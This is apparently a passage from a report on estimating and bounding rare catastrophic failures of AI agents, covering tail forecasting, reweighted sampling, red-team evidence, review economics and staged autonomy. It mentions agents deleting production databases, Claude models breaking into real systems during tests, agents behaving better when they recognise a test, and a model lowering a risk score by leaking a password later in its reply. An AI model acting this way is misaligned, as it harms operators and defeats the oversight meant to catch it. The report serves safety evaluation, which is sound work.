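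*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast. The line must stay straight out to the number of queries in deployment, and the test set must contain the kinds of query that will be most dangerous in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050 and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

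They also built a case in which the second assumption usually fails. A model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are attacks that a computer has optimized against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, so the line describes only the ordinary prompts, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one attack.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging forecasts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They used 30% of 7,725 harmful queries to closely predict the worst risk among the other 70%. But the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, split at random, so nearly every question in the 70% also had paraphrases in the 30%. This overlap makes the second assumption much easier to meet than it would be for an agent starting a new kind of work.

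Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast fits it better. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks far less likely. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. Without the safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

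### Searching for failures and reweighting them

Testers can also run an adversarial search, in which a person or program keeps changing the agent's instructions or surroundings until something goes wrong. This can find failures quickly, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that it shows where and how a model fails, not how often. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

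Importance sampling turns such a search into an estimate. Testers deliberately create dangerous situations more often than they occur in ordinary work, then give each failure less weight to compensate:

weight = probability in ordinary work / probability in the test

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failures / number of tests

Suppose agent B deletes the production database in two situations. In the first, an old configuration file labels the production database as a test copy. This comes up in one action in 1,000, and B deletes the database in 30% of those cases. In the second, the disk is full and B decides to free space. This also comes up in one action in 1,000, and B deletes the database in 20% of those cases. The overall rate is 0.001 × 0.3 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

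The testers know only about the configuration file. They recreate that situation 1,000 times on a copy of the system and see 300 deletions. The situation has a probability of 0.001 in ordinary work and 1 in the test, so each deletion has a weight of 0.001:

300 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.0003

The 95% confidence interval is 0.027% to 0.033%. The testers would need about 1.4 million actions from ordinary work to get an equally precise estimate. But the interval is well below the true rate of 0.05% because they never filled the disk. Running more tests with the configuration file would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

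One precaution is to include ordinary actions in the tests, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does to keep the weights bounded. If 500 of the 1,000 tests are ordinary actions, no weight can exceed 2. But about 90% of the time, those 500 actions include no deletion caused by a full disk, and the estimate stays near 0.03%. When they do include one, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 0.23%, more than four times the correct rate of 0.05%. The estimates would average out to the correct rate over many repetitions, but the company will probably run the set of tests only once.

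In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) warned that ordinary testing of agents trained by trial and error can miss catastrophic failures entirely, sometimes even when it uses as much computing power as training did. They looked for dangerous situations by studying related agents that were less robust and so failed more often. This let them estimate failure rates orders of magnitude faster than with ordinary testing. The method works if the weaker agents fail in the same situations as the stronger one. Wu and Hilton applied the idea to language models, estimating how often random inputs make a model produce a particular next word.

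**Testing an unsafe copy of the model.** More recent methods keep the input fixed and change the model. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

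Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the unsafe version directly and have estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They tested their method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For events of the simplest kind with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included in the comparison. The models were small, with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

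Both methods can miss a failure the same way the testers missed the full disk. The unsafe model has to produce every kind of failure the original can, and do so reasonably often. Yang and colleagues note that testers can't confirm this from the weights they observe, because a kind of failure that never appears in testing has no weights.

Reichherzer and colleagues found cases where reweighted estimates of failure rates were far off. They made Qwen3-8B's coding mistakes more common by reversing the effect of its safety training, then checked their estimates against direct counts. On one programming task, none of the original model's faulty programs appeared among the mistakes they had sampled, and the two reweighted estimates were 1.3% and 1.6% of the true rate. On another task with the same problem, one reweighted estimate was 11 times too high because a single rare failure dominated it.

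Their own method does better here by extrapolating. It measures how quickly the failure rate changes as they strengthen or weaken the reversal, and extends that trend back to the trained model. For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. Extrapolation can also go wrong, and for one target the estimate was only 12% of the true rate. Comparing the extrapolated estimate with the reweighted one is a useful check, though agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

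Each of these estimates applies to one exact prompt, and a small change in wording can change the estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful questions without trying to trick the model being tested. One paraphrase of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model from about one in a million to 19%. A company that measures the risk of deletion for one phrasing of a task therefore knows little about the risk for the task in general, and should average over many phrasings.

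Angell and colleagues also needed access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its agent from a developer usually lacks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* proposes a way to make the estimate without this access. The method requires testers to specify a probability distribution over prompts, so the estimate is only as relevant as that distribution.

Deliberately provoking failures in tests can itself do damage, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out. The Claude models that broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests had been told they were in a simulation. Before a company tries to provoke its agent into deleting a database, it should make sure the agent can't reach the real one.

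### Splitting a dangerous task into milestones

Some disasters take several steps, and an agent that rarely completes all of them may complete the early ones fairly often. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the steps of generating a single answer. The method periodically checks which partial answers seem most likely to end in the rare event, and uses more of the remaining samples to continue those. It samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need an unsafe copy.

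The milestone method applies a similar idea to whole tasks. Testers list the steps an agent would have to complete, set up the situation at the start of each one, and see whether the agent can complete that step. In the test that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyze, Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four steps.

The advantage comes from multiplication. Forty failed attempts at a complete task would give an upper bound of 8.8% on the chance of completing it, at 97.5% confidence, because (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 0.025. If testers instead divide the forty attempts among four steps, the least favorable case is a success rate of 8.8% at every step. The chance of passing all four in a row is then:

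0.088^4 ≈ 0.00006

That is about one in 16,600, so the same number of attempts gives a bound more than a thousand times lower.

For continued use, the bound depends on whether a failure resets the agent's progress. If it does, a run of four successes could end at any of *B* − 3 places in *B* attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most:

(B − 3) × 0.00006

This chance stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raised the limit to 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress and the rate is 8.8% per attempt, the chance is about 0.8% after 10 attempts and 1.2% after 11, so the limit is 10.

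A company can influence which of these applies. If stealing customer data requires the agent to find a password, log in, locate the records and send them out, the company could change the password and clear the agent's notes after every failed session, which would give it a better case for using the higher limit. But the method doesn't help with a database that the agent can delete in a single command, because that disaster has only one milestone.

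The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the test, whatever happened earlier in the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test doesn't check this assumption. The agent may reach a step with information that the testers left out of the prepared version, or find a route that skips a step. They cite earlier work in which milestone estimates were lower than the rate at which agents completed the whole task.

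Multiplying the success rates of individual steps is especially unreliable when the steps share a hidden common cause. Suppose one session in 100 contains an administrator's password, and an agent that has it passes all four steps, while an agent without it passes none. There is a 67% chance that forty tests in separate sessions will all fail. Even with the true success rate of each step, multiplying the four rates gives a completion rate of one in 100 million, but the agent actually completes the task in one session in 100, which is a million times as often. The same clustering within sessions makes a thousand actions from 20 sessions less informative than a thousand independent actions.

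### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but didn't. The coding agent might connect to the production database by mistake and only read from it, or try to delete a table and find that it lacks permission. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a company can count them much sooner. To get from near misses to catastrophes, it needs a second number:

catastrophe rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

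Suppose the agent connected to the wrong database 20 times in its 1,000 actions and deleted nothing. The near-miss rate is about 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 3.1%. By the rule of three, 20 harmless wrong connections put an upper bound of about 3/20 on the chance that one leads to a deletion. Multiplying the two gives:

20/1,000 × 3/20 = 3/1,000

The 20 cancels, so counting near misses in the same record doesn't by itself lower the company's bound. Counting them helps when the company can learn the second number some other way.

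The company could, for example, recreate the wrong connection 1,000 times on a copy of the system. If the agent deletes nothing, the bound on the chance of a deletion after a wrong connection falls to 0.3%. Multiplying this by the 2% near-miss rate gives 0.006%, or 0.009% if the company cautiously uses 3.1% as the near-miss rate. This splits the disaster into two milestones, the wrong connection and the deletion, and the company must again assume that the agent behaves on the copy as it would on the real system.

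This bound covers only deletions that begin with a wrong connection. An agent that connects to the right database but misunderstands an instruction to "clear the old data" can cause the same disaster without a near miss. If half of all deletions come from misunderstood instructions like this, a fix that prevents 90% of wrong connections will prevent only 45% of deletions, even though the near-miss count falls sharply.

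Near misses help estimate the risk of catastrophes only to the extent that the two share causes. Schwarzer and Niekum make a similar point about their risk scores, which measure how close a model comes to failure on each input. If a model's behavior on common inputs is a poor guide to its behavior on rare ones, a forecast based only on common inputs will fail, however good the method. Most of the 30 proposals that the coding agent's reviewer refused were probably clumsy or went beyond the request, so counting them as near misses would be little help in estimating the risk of deletions.

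Yang and colleagues' work suggests a better way to define a near miss. To train their unsafe model, they need a signal that is easier to measure than the failure itself. They discuss an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal for the delete command alone would also pick up harmless attempts by agents without the permissions. They consider this acceptable because including harmless cases mainly wastes samples, whereas leaving out a route to the failure can ruin the estimate. By the same logic, a company should count every attempted deletion as a near miss, including those that could never have worked, not just those that alarmed someone.

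A company should also be careful about training an agent to have fewer near misses. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking a password later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. They checked for this by sampling longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and in 170 of those the leak came only after the first word or word fragment. The trained model never leaked it. A company could similarly keep one measure of near misses out of training and use it only to check the result.

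### How differently safe and unsafe agents respond

Whichever method a company uses, a clean result is strong evidence only if an unsafe agent would probably have produced a different one. Kaur expresses this with two numbers. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test draws out the harmful behavior if the system is unsafe, and *q*₀ the chance if it is acceptably safe. A test that finds nothing then provides this many bits of evidence for safety:

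|log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

Suppose a skilled red team, a group that tries to make the system misbehave, would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine (0.9/0.1), which is log₂(9), or 3.17 bits of evidence. An evaluator who started at even odds should then put the chance that the system is unsafe at 10%.

When the choice is between harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, a passive test that runs through a fixed list of prompts needs about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence as a single result with Kaur's probabilities of 90% and 10%. The coding agent's 1,000 clean actions provided only 0.72 bits in favor of agent A over agent B. Kaur's probabilities are illustrative, but they show why a few well-designed tests can provide more evidence than months of routine approvals.

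A red team's high success rate against unsafe systems isn't enough to make its failures informative. If the team would also succeed against 90% of safe systems, its failure provides no evidence. If it would succeed against 85% of safe systems, five separate failures provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failure by the team in the first example. Kaur therefore criticizes reports that give only the share of attacks that succeeded.

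The red team's whole campaign also counts as one trial. Even if an expert sends 100 prompts, they are not separate trials, because the expert chooses each one based on the previous answers. A second trial requires starting again without shared information, preferably with a different person. Counting each prompt as a trial would inflate 3.17 bits to 317.

To estimate *q*₁, testers need a system they know is unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. For the coding agent, they could build a version that deletes the database under certain conditions and see how often a red team unfamiliar with those conditions exposes it. If the team succeeds in 18 of 20 separate campaigns, the 95% interval for *q*₁ runs from about 68% to 99%. If *q*₁ is 68% and *q*₀ is still 10%, a failed campaign provides about 1.5 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a system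 the testers already know is safe. If they know only an upper bound on *q*₀, using that bound gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

The positive control must also behave like the agent the company is evaluating. An agent that recognizes a test and behaves better during it will be harder to expose than the control was, so finding no failures will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

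## Whether any sample size can justify an irreversible action

Better tests can lower the bound on an agent's catastrophe rate, but a company still has to decide how low is low enough to stop reviewing. That depends on what review costs and how much harm it prevents.

### The break-even failure rate

Suppose reviewing an action costs *c*, a catastrophe costs *L*, and reviewers stop a share *d* of catastrophes. If the agent's catastrophe rate is *p*, review prevents expected harm of *pdL* per action. Dropping it pays only if that is less than *c*, which means:

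p < c/(dL)

Suppose reviewing an action costs $1 (*c*), the price of 30 seconds of a developer's time at $120 an hour, and a catastrophic action causes a loss of $10 million (*L*). With perfect review, the break-even rate is one catastrophic action in 10 million. By the rule of three, the company needs about 30 million clean actions to show that the agent's rate is lower than that, which takes 120 years at 1,000 actions per working day. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the break-even rate rises to about 7.4 in 10 million, and about 4 million clean actions are enough.

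| Cost of one failure | Break-even rate with perfect review | Clean actions needed | Clean actions needed at a 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1% | 300 | 40 |
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 4,100 |
| $2 million | 1 in 2 million | 6 million | 820,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 4.1 million |

A large enough record can justify even an irreversible action in principle, but real records are far too short. The promotion rules compared earlier use counts of at most 100 actions. If review is perfect, 100 actions are enough to stop checking only those actions that can lose no more than about $33.

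The last column also shows that a company paying $1 for a glance at each prompt gets about a seventh of the protection it may think it is buying. Human review adds even less if an automated check stays in place, because *d* is then only the share of catastrophes that the person would catch and the automated check would miss. In Anthropic's test, people caught just six of the 1,053 dangerous commands after the classifier had let them through. With *d* that low, the human check costs more than it saves if the catastrophe rate is below about one in 57,000.

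A smaller sample requirement doesn't mean a safer agent, however. At the break-even rate for a 13.6% catch rate, the expected loss is $7.35 per action without review and $6.35 with it, plus $1 for the review. If the action is worth only $5 to the company, the company shouldn't let the agent take it, with or without review.

The figure of 4 million also assumes that somebody eventually notices the catastrophes that reviewers miss. If the harm stays hidden, the bound on the catastrophe rate is 3/(*nd*). The catch rate then cancels out, so the company again needs 30 million clean actions, however good its reviewers are.

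The formula accounts only for expected harm. If a single catastrophe would bankrupt a company, it should insist on a lower rate than the formula allows. It should also be careful about the value of *L*, because the average loss may be impossible to estimate when losses are heavy-tailed.

### What certification tests can establish

Some researchers propose certifying AI systems with fixed statistical thresholds, which works for modest failure rates. An agent can meet the 5% limit in *CORE-RL* with 45 test episodes if it never fails, but it needs 77 if it fails once, 306 if ten times and 2,275 if 100 times. If review costs $1 and catches every mistake, it breaks even at a 5% failure rate when each mistake costs $20.

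The researchers tested agents trained by four methods on three simulated robot tasks, with 10,000 episodes for each agent and set of conditions. An episode counted as a failure if the agent didn't complete the task or broke its safety limit, so an agent couldn't get a good safety result by giving up early. Under normal conditions, only two of the 12 agents passed.

One of the two controllers ran a simulated four-legged robot and failed in 0.81% of episodes. When the researchers added random noise to the robot's movements, at 5% of their range, it failed in 13% of episodes. When they added the same amount of noise to its sensors instead, it failed in 92%. The certificate was therefore valid for the tested conditions but a poor guide to the failure rate under slightly different ones.

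This agent never broke its safety limit in 10,000 normal episodes, which put the upper bound on its violation rate at about 0.04%. That bound is good for a test of this length, but it is still more than 4,000 times the break-even rate for a $10 million loss.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to choose the permitted failure rate publicly, before any testing. The developer then tests the system on random variations of its inputs and receives a certificate if the upper bound on its failure rate is below the limit. Fixing the limit first stops a developer from choosing one the system has already met. It also forces regulators to say how much risk they accept, which Levy and Perl argue existing AI laws don't do.

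Their example is an automatic braking system for cars, with a limit of one failure in a billion, taken from aviation. They point out that the developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give it. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. For 99% confidence, it requires:

n = ln(100)/(2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

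Running the number of tests that Hoeffding's inequality requires would take 73,000 years at a million tests per second, even if none failed. The exact formula for a record with no failures requires only 4.6 billion tests, because rare failures vary much less than Hoeffding's inequality allows for. Aviation's limit on failures is per hour, so a braking system that checks ten images per second would need a failure rate per image 36,000 times lower to meet it.

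Levy and Perl's method also assumes that certain confidence scores from the model follow a bell curve, and uses the curve to calculate the chance of a failure. In one test on a language model, its estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, even though the scores didn't fit the curve. An error of that size hardly matters when the limit is 5%, but it is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random tests can miss a narrow group of catastrophic inputs, and that the certificate no longer applies if conditions move outside the tested range.

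### One failure in a billion hours

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the classic argument against certifying extreme safety by testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They consider software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure. Ten thousand copies tested in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

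They also examined two ways of shortening the test. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Using data from six programs, they calculated that the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If versions fail independently, the chance that two fail on the same input is tiny. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

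Testing may not reveal that versions fail together. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed the failures were independent would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. A company makes the same mistake if it multiplies the miss rates of a classifier and a human reviewer without checking whether both miss the same commands.

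Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input per day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the first failure should appear after about 1.3 years of testing. This exception may apply to AI agents because a company can run many copies in simulation. At ten seconds per action, 1,000 copies could take 30 million actions in about three and a half days.

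The company can therefore simulate 30 million actions, but the simulation has to include nearly everything that happens in real work, because clean results put no upper bound on the risk in situations the simulation leaves out. The company also needs a reliable way to judge every result.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either settle for a requirement that tests can check or keep a stricter one and give up measuring whether software meets it. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that Western aviation regulators have done the second. For design faults, they ask for evidence of good engineering practice instead of statistical proof. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports that the main software standard has 71 objectives for the most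 critical programs, including checks that trace the code back to its requirements.

This approach has worked well. Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the standard. That count excludes crashes in which the software followed a faulty specification, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The same checks are also hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, since engineers can't trace its behavior to particular lines of code.

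### Extending autonomy in stages

A company can ask whether an agent will get through the next limited period safely, rather than try to prove that it is safe for its whole working life. Rushby and colleagues suggest that aircraft certification already works this way in practice. A new type of aircraft may have made about 1,000 test flights, while the whole fleet may eventually make a billion. The test flights can't show that the billion will be safe, but together with confidence in the engineering they can support flying a small fleet for six months. If those months pass without a failure, they support a longer period with a larger fleet.

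Bishop and colleagues work out how much each stage can safely add. Let *P* be the assessor's belief, before seeing the record, that the system never fails. If it can fail, let *q* be its failure rate. After *n* clean actions, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is:

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

The assessor doesn't know *q* and therefore uses the value that gives the lowest result, as in the earlier conservative calculations.

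Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the coding agent never fails catastrophically, and it has completed 1,000 clean actions. Let *s* be the chance that a flawed agent would have got through those 1,000. For the next 1,000, the formula becomes:

(9 + s²)/(9 + s)

If the 90% is right, the agent has at least a 97.4% chance of completing another 1,000 actions without a catastrophe and at least a 92.7% chance of completing another 10,000. The minimum for 1,000 actions occurs when *s* is about 0.49, or a catastrophe rate of about one in 1,390. For 10,000 actions, *s*² becomes *s*¹¹, and the minimum occurs at a rate of about one in 4,040.

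These guarantees are useful but may not justify dropping review. A 2.6% chance of a $10 million loss has an expected cost of about $263,000, while leaving 1,000 actions unreviewed saves $1,000. Skipping review in the next stage breaks even only after about 263,000 clean actions, assuming the same prior, perfect review, and a next stage as long as the record so far. That is less than 1% of the 30 million clean actions needed under the rule of three, because of the prior.

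These guarantees cover a number of actions rather than a length of time, so a company that runs more copies of the agent reaches the limit sooner. Bishop and colleagues show this effect for a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the record supports five times as much future operation as past operation, and the fleet grows at a constant rate, the guarantee lasts only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times as long as the past period.

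In one example, five vehicles drive for two years and the manufacturer then adds ten more each month. The period for which there is 95% confidence of no accident shrinks to ten months. If the manufacturer adds only three a month for the first year, that period never drops below about 15 months.

The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its work changes. It also can't continue after an accident, because the assessor can no longer believe that the system never fails. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a single serious accident would be alarming anyway.

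### Testing the prior

The table repeats the calculation for other initial beliefs, again after 1,000 clean actions.

| Belief that the agent never fails catastrophically | Guaranteed chance for the next 1,000 actions | Guaranteed chance for the next 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 10% | 48.1% | 15.7% |

As the period gets longer, each guarantee falls toward the original belief.

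Over long periods, exactly what the assessor believes also matters. If the assessor is 90% confident that the agent fails at most once in a million actions, rather than that it never fails, the guarantee for the next 10,000 actions hardly changes, but the guarantee for the next million falls from about 90% to 33%.

Bishop and colleagues think that engineers can reasonably believe that a simple system in controlled surroundings, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, never fails. They don't expect this for self-driving cars sold to the public, which depend heavily on machine learning and meet unpredictable traffic. A coding agent with shell access is more like the car than the crane.

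Rushby and colleagues suggest two ways to check such a belief. Researchers can ask certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems that met the same standard would ever have the failure, or they can count how many such systems have never had it in use. A company could do the second with agents it promoted in the past. To support the 90% figure at 95% confidence, it would need 29 comparable deployments that never had a catastrophe. An agent retired after six months wouldn't really count, because it might have failed later.

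Expensive engineering doesn't always justify confidence. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

### Learning when mistakes are permanent

So far the agent has been a fixed system that the company observes. An agent that keeps learning might become safer, but the usual way to learn is by trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that the theory behind this method generally assumes that no single mistake is too serious. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards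 forever. The agent can find out which is which only by choosing one, and then it can't go back.

In the 2024 paper, the agent can either act in each new situation or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the probability of avoiding it throughout. The agent should do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of situations.

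Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of situations becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of situations grows, even if the mentor would never cause one.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, all equally common. In each, one of two actions is safe and the other has an average chance of catastrophe of one in 40,000. Learning the safe action for one kind gives no information about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 times which action is safe learns the answer for at most 1,000 kinds. It guesses in the other 9,000 and is wrong about half the time. Over a million actions, it makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−11.25), or about one in 77,000.

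Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by adding two assumptions. One is that the mentor follows a rule simple enough for an agent to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes are tolerable. The other is local generalization, which means an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The difference in risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

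The agent then mostly follows the rule it has learned so far, and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the series gets longer, the agent's total extra risk over the whole series, compared with the mentor's, falls toward zero, and so does the share of situations in which it asks.

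The guarantee takes effect slowly when situations are complicated. If describing a situation takes *n* numbers, the limit on questions over *T* actions grows as:

T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2))

Ignoring constants and smaller terms, an agent might ask up to 100,000 questions in a million actions if each situation can be described with one number, and about 720,000 if it takes ten. A coding agent's situations probably take many more.

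The agent also needs a good measure of similarity. In the 2025 paper's example, two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, probably carry about the same cancer risk. Shell commands are harder to compare, because changing one word can make a harmless command catastrophic. The agent must recognize unfamiliar situations, which is still difficult according to the paper, but it doesn't need a complete map of similar ones.

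The result also depends on the mentor, since the agent becomes only nearly as safe as the person it learns from. Someone who approves prompts by habit is a poor mentor. Plaut and colleagues think that if nobody can do a high-stakes task with almost perfect safety, it may be better not to use AI for it.

### Substitutes for a longer record

The 2025 paper lists the assumptions that let an agent learn with a guarantee. Either all mistakes are recoverable, or the agent knows enough beforehand to avoid the dangerous ones, or it can get outside help. A company can try to make these assumptions true instead of collecting millions more actions.

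**Limiting exposure** means restricting how much the agent may do before the next review. With the 90% prior and 1,000 clean actions, the company can keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% by allowing only about 290 more actions. This limits the total risk, but each action is as dangerous as before. A 1% chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $100,000, while the 290 actions save the company $290. Exposure limits are therefore most useful when combined with a measure that reduces the loss or the failure rate.

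Making actions reversible reduces the loss itself. Suppose the database software keeps deleted tables for 30 days instead of erasing them immediately, and restoring one costs $5,000 in lost time. With perfect review, the break-even rate rises from one in 10 million to one in 5,000, and the company needs about 15,000 clean actions instead of 30 million.

That assumes the restoration always works. If it fails once in 1,000 attempts and the company then loses the full $10 million, the average cost of a deletion is $15,000, and the company needs 45,000 clean actions. But the company can measure this failure rate by deleting and restoring copies, where a failed restoration would do no harm. About 3,000 successful restorations would show that the rate is below one in 1,000. The agent must not have access to the holding area, or it could delete the tables there too.

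Many actions can't be made reversible in this way. A company can hold outgoing email for ten minutes, but it can't take back a customer list that a stranger has already read.

**Separate authorization** keeps a person in charge of the irreversible actions that remain. Suppose these make up five of every 1,000 actions. Reviewing all 1,000 at $1 each costs $1,000. Reviewing only those five at $100 each costs $500 and, at the same hourly rate, gives each action 50 minutes of attention, which is long enough to test it on a copy of the system. If all the catastrophes are among those five actions and the closer review raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 60%, the company catches more than four times as many catastrophes at half the cost.

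A promotion rule for this class would still take far too long to be useful. If only irreversible actions can be catastrophic, an overall limit of one in 10 million allows a rate of one in 50,000 within the class. Showing that an agent meets this limit takes about 150,000 clean irreversible actions, or 120 years at five per working day. This is as long as before, because counting these actions separately reduces the number needed but also makes the record grow more slowly. The company should require authorization for these actions permanently, whatever the agent's record.

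The software must also identify irreversible actions correctly, which it can't do from command names alone. A safer design keeps the password for destructive operations out of the agent's reach and has a separate program release it for one approved action at a time. If the software mislabeled a destructive script, the script would then fail because it lacked permission.
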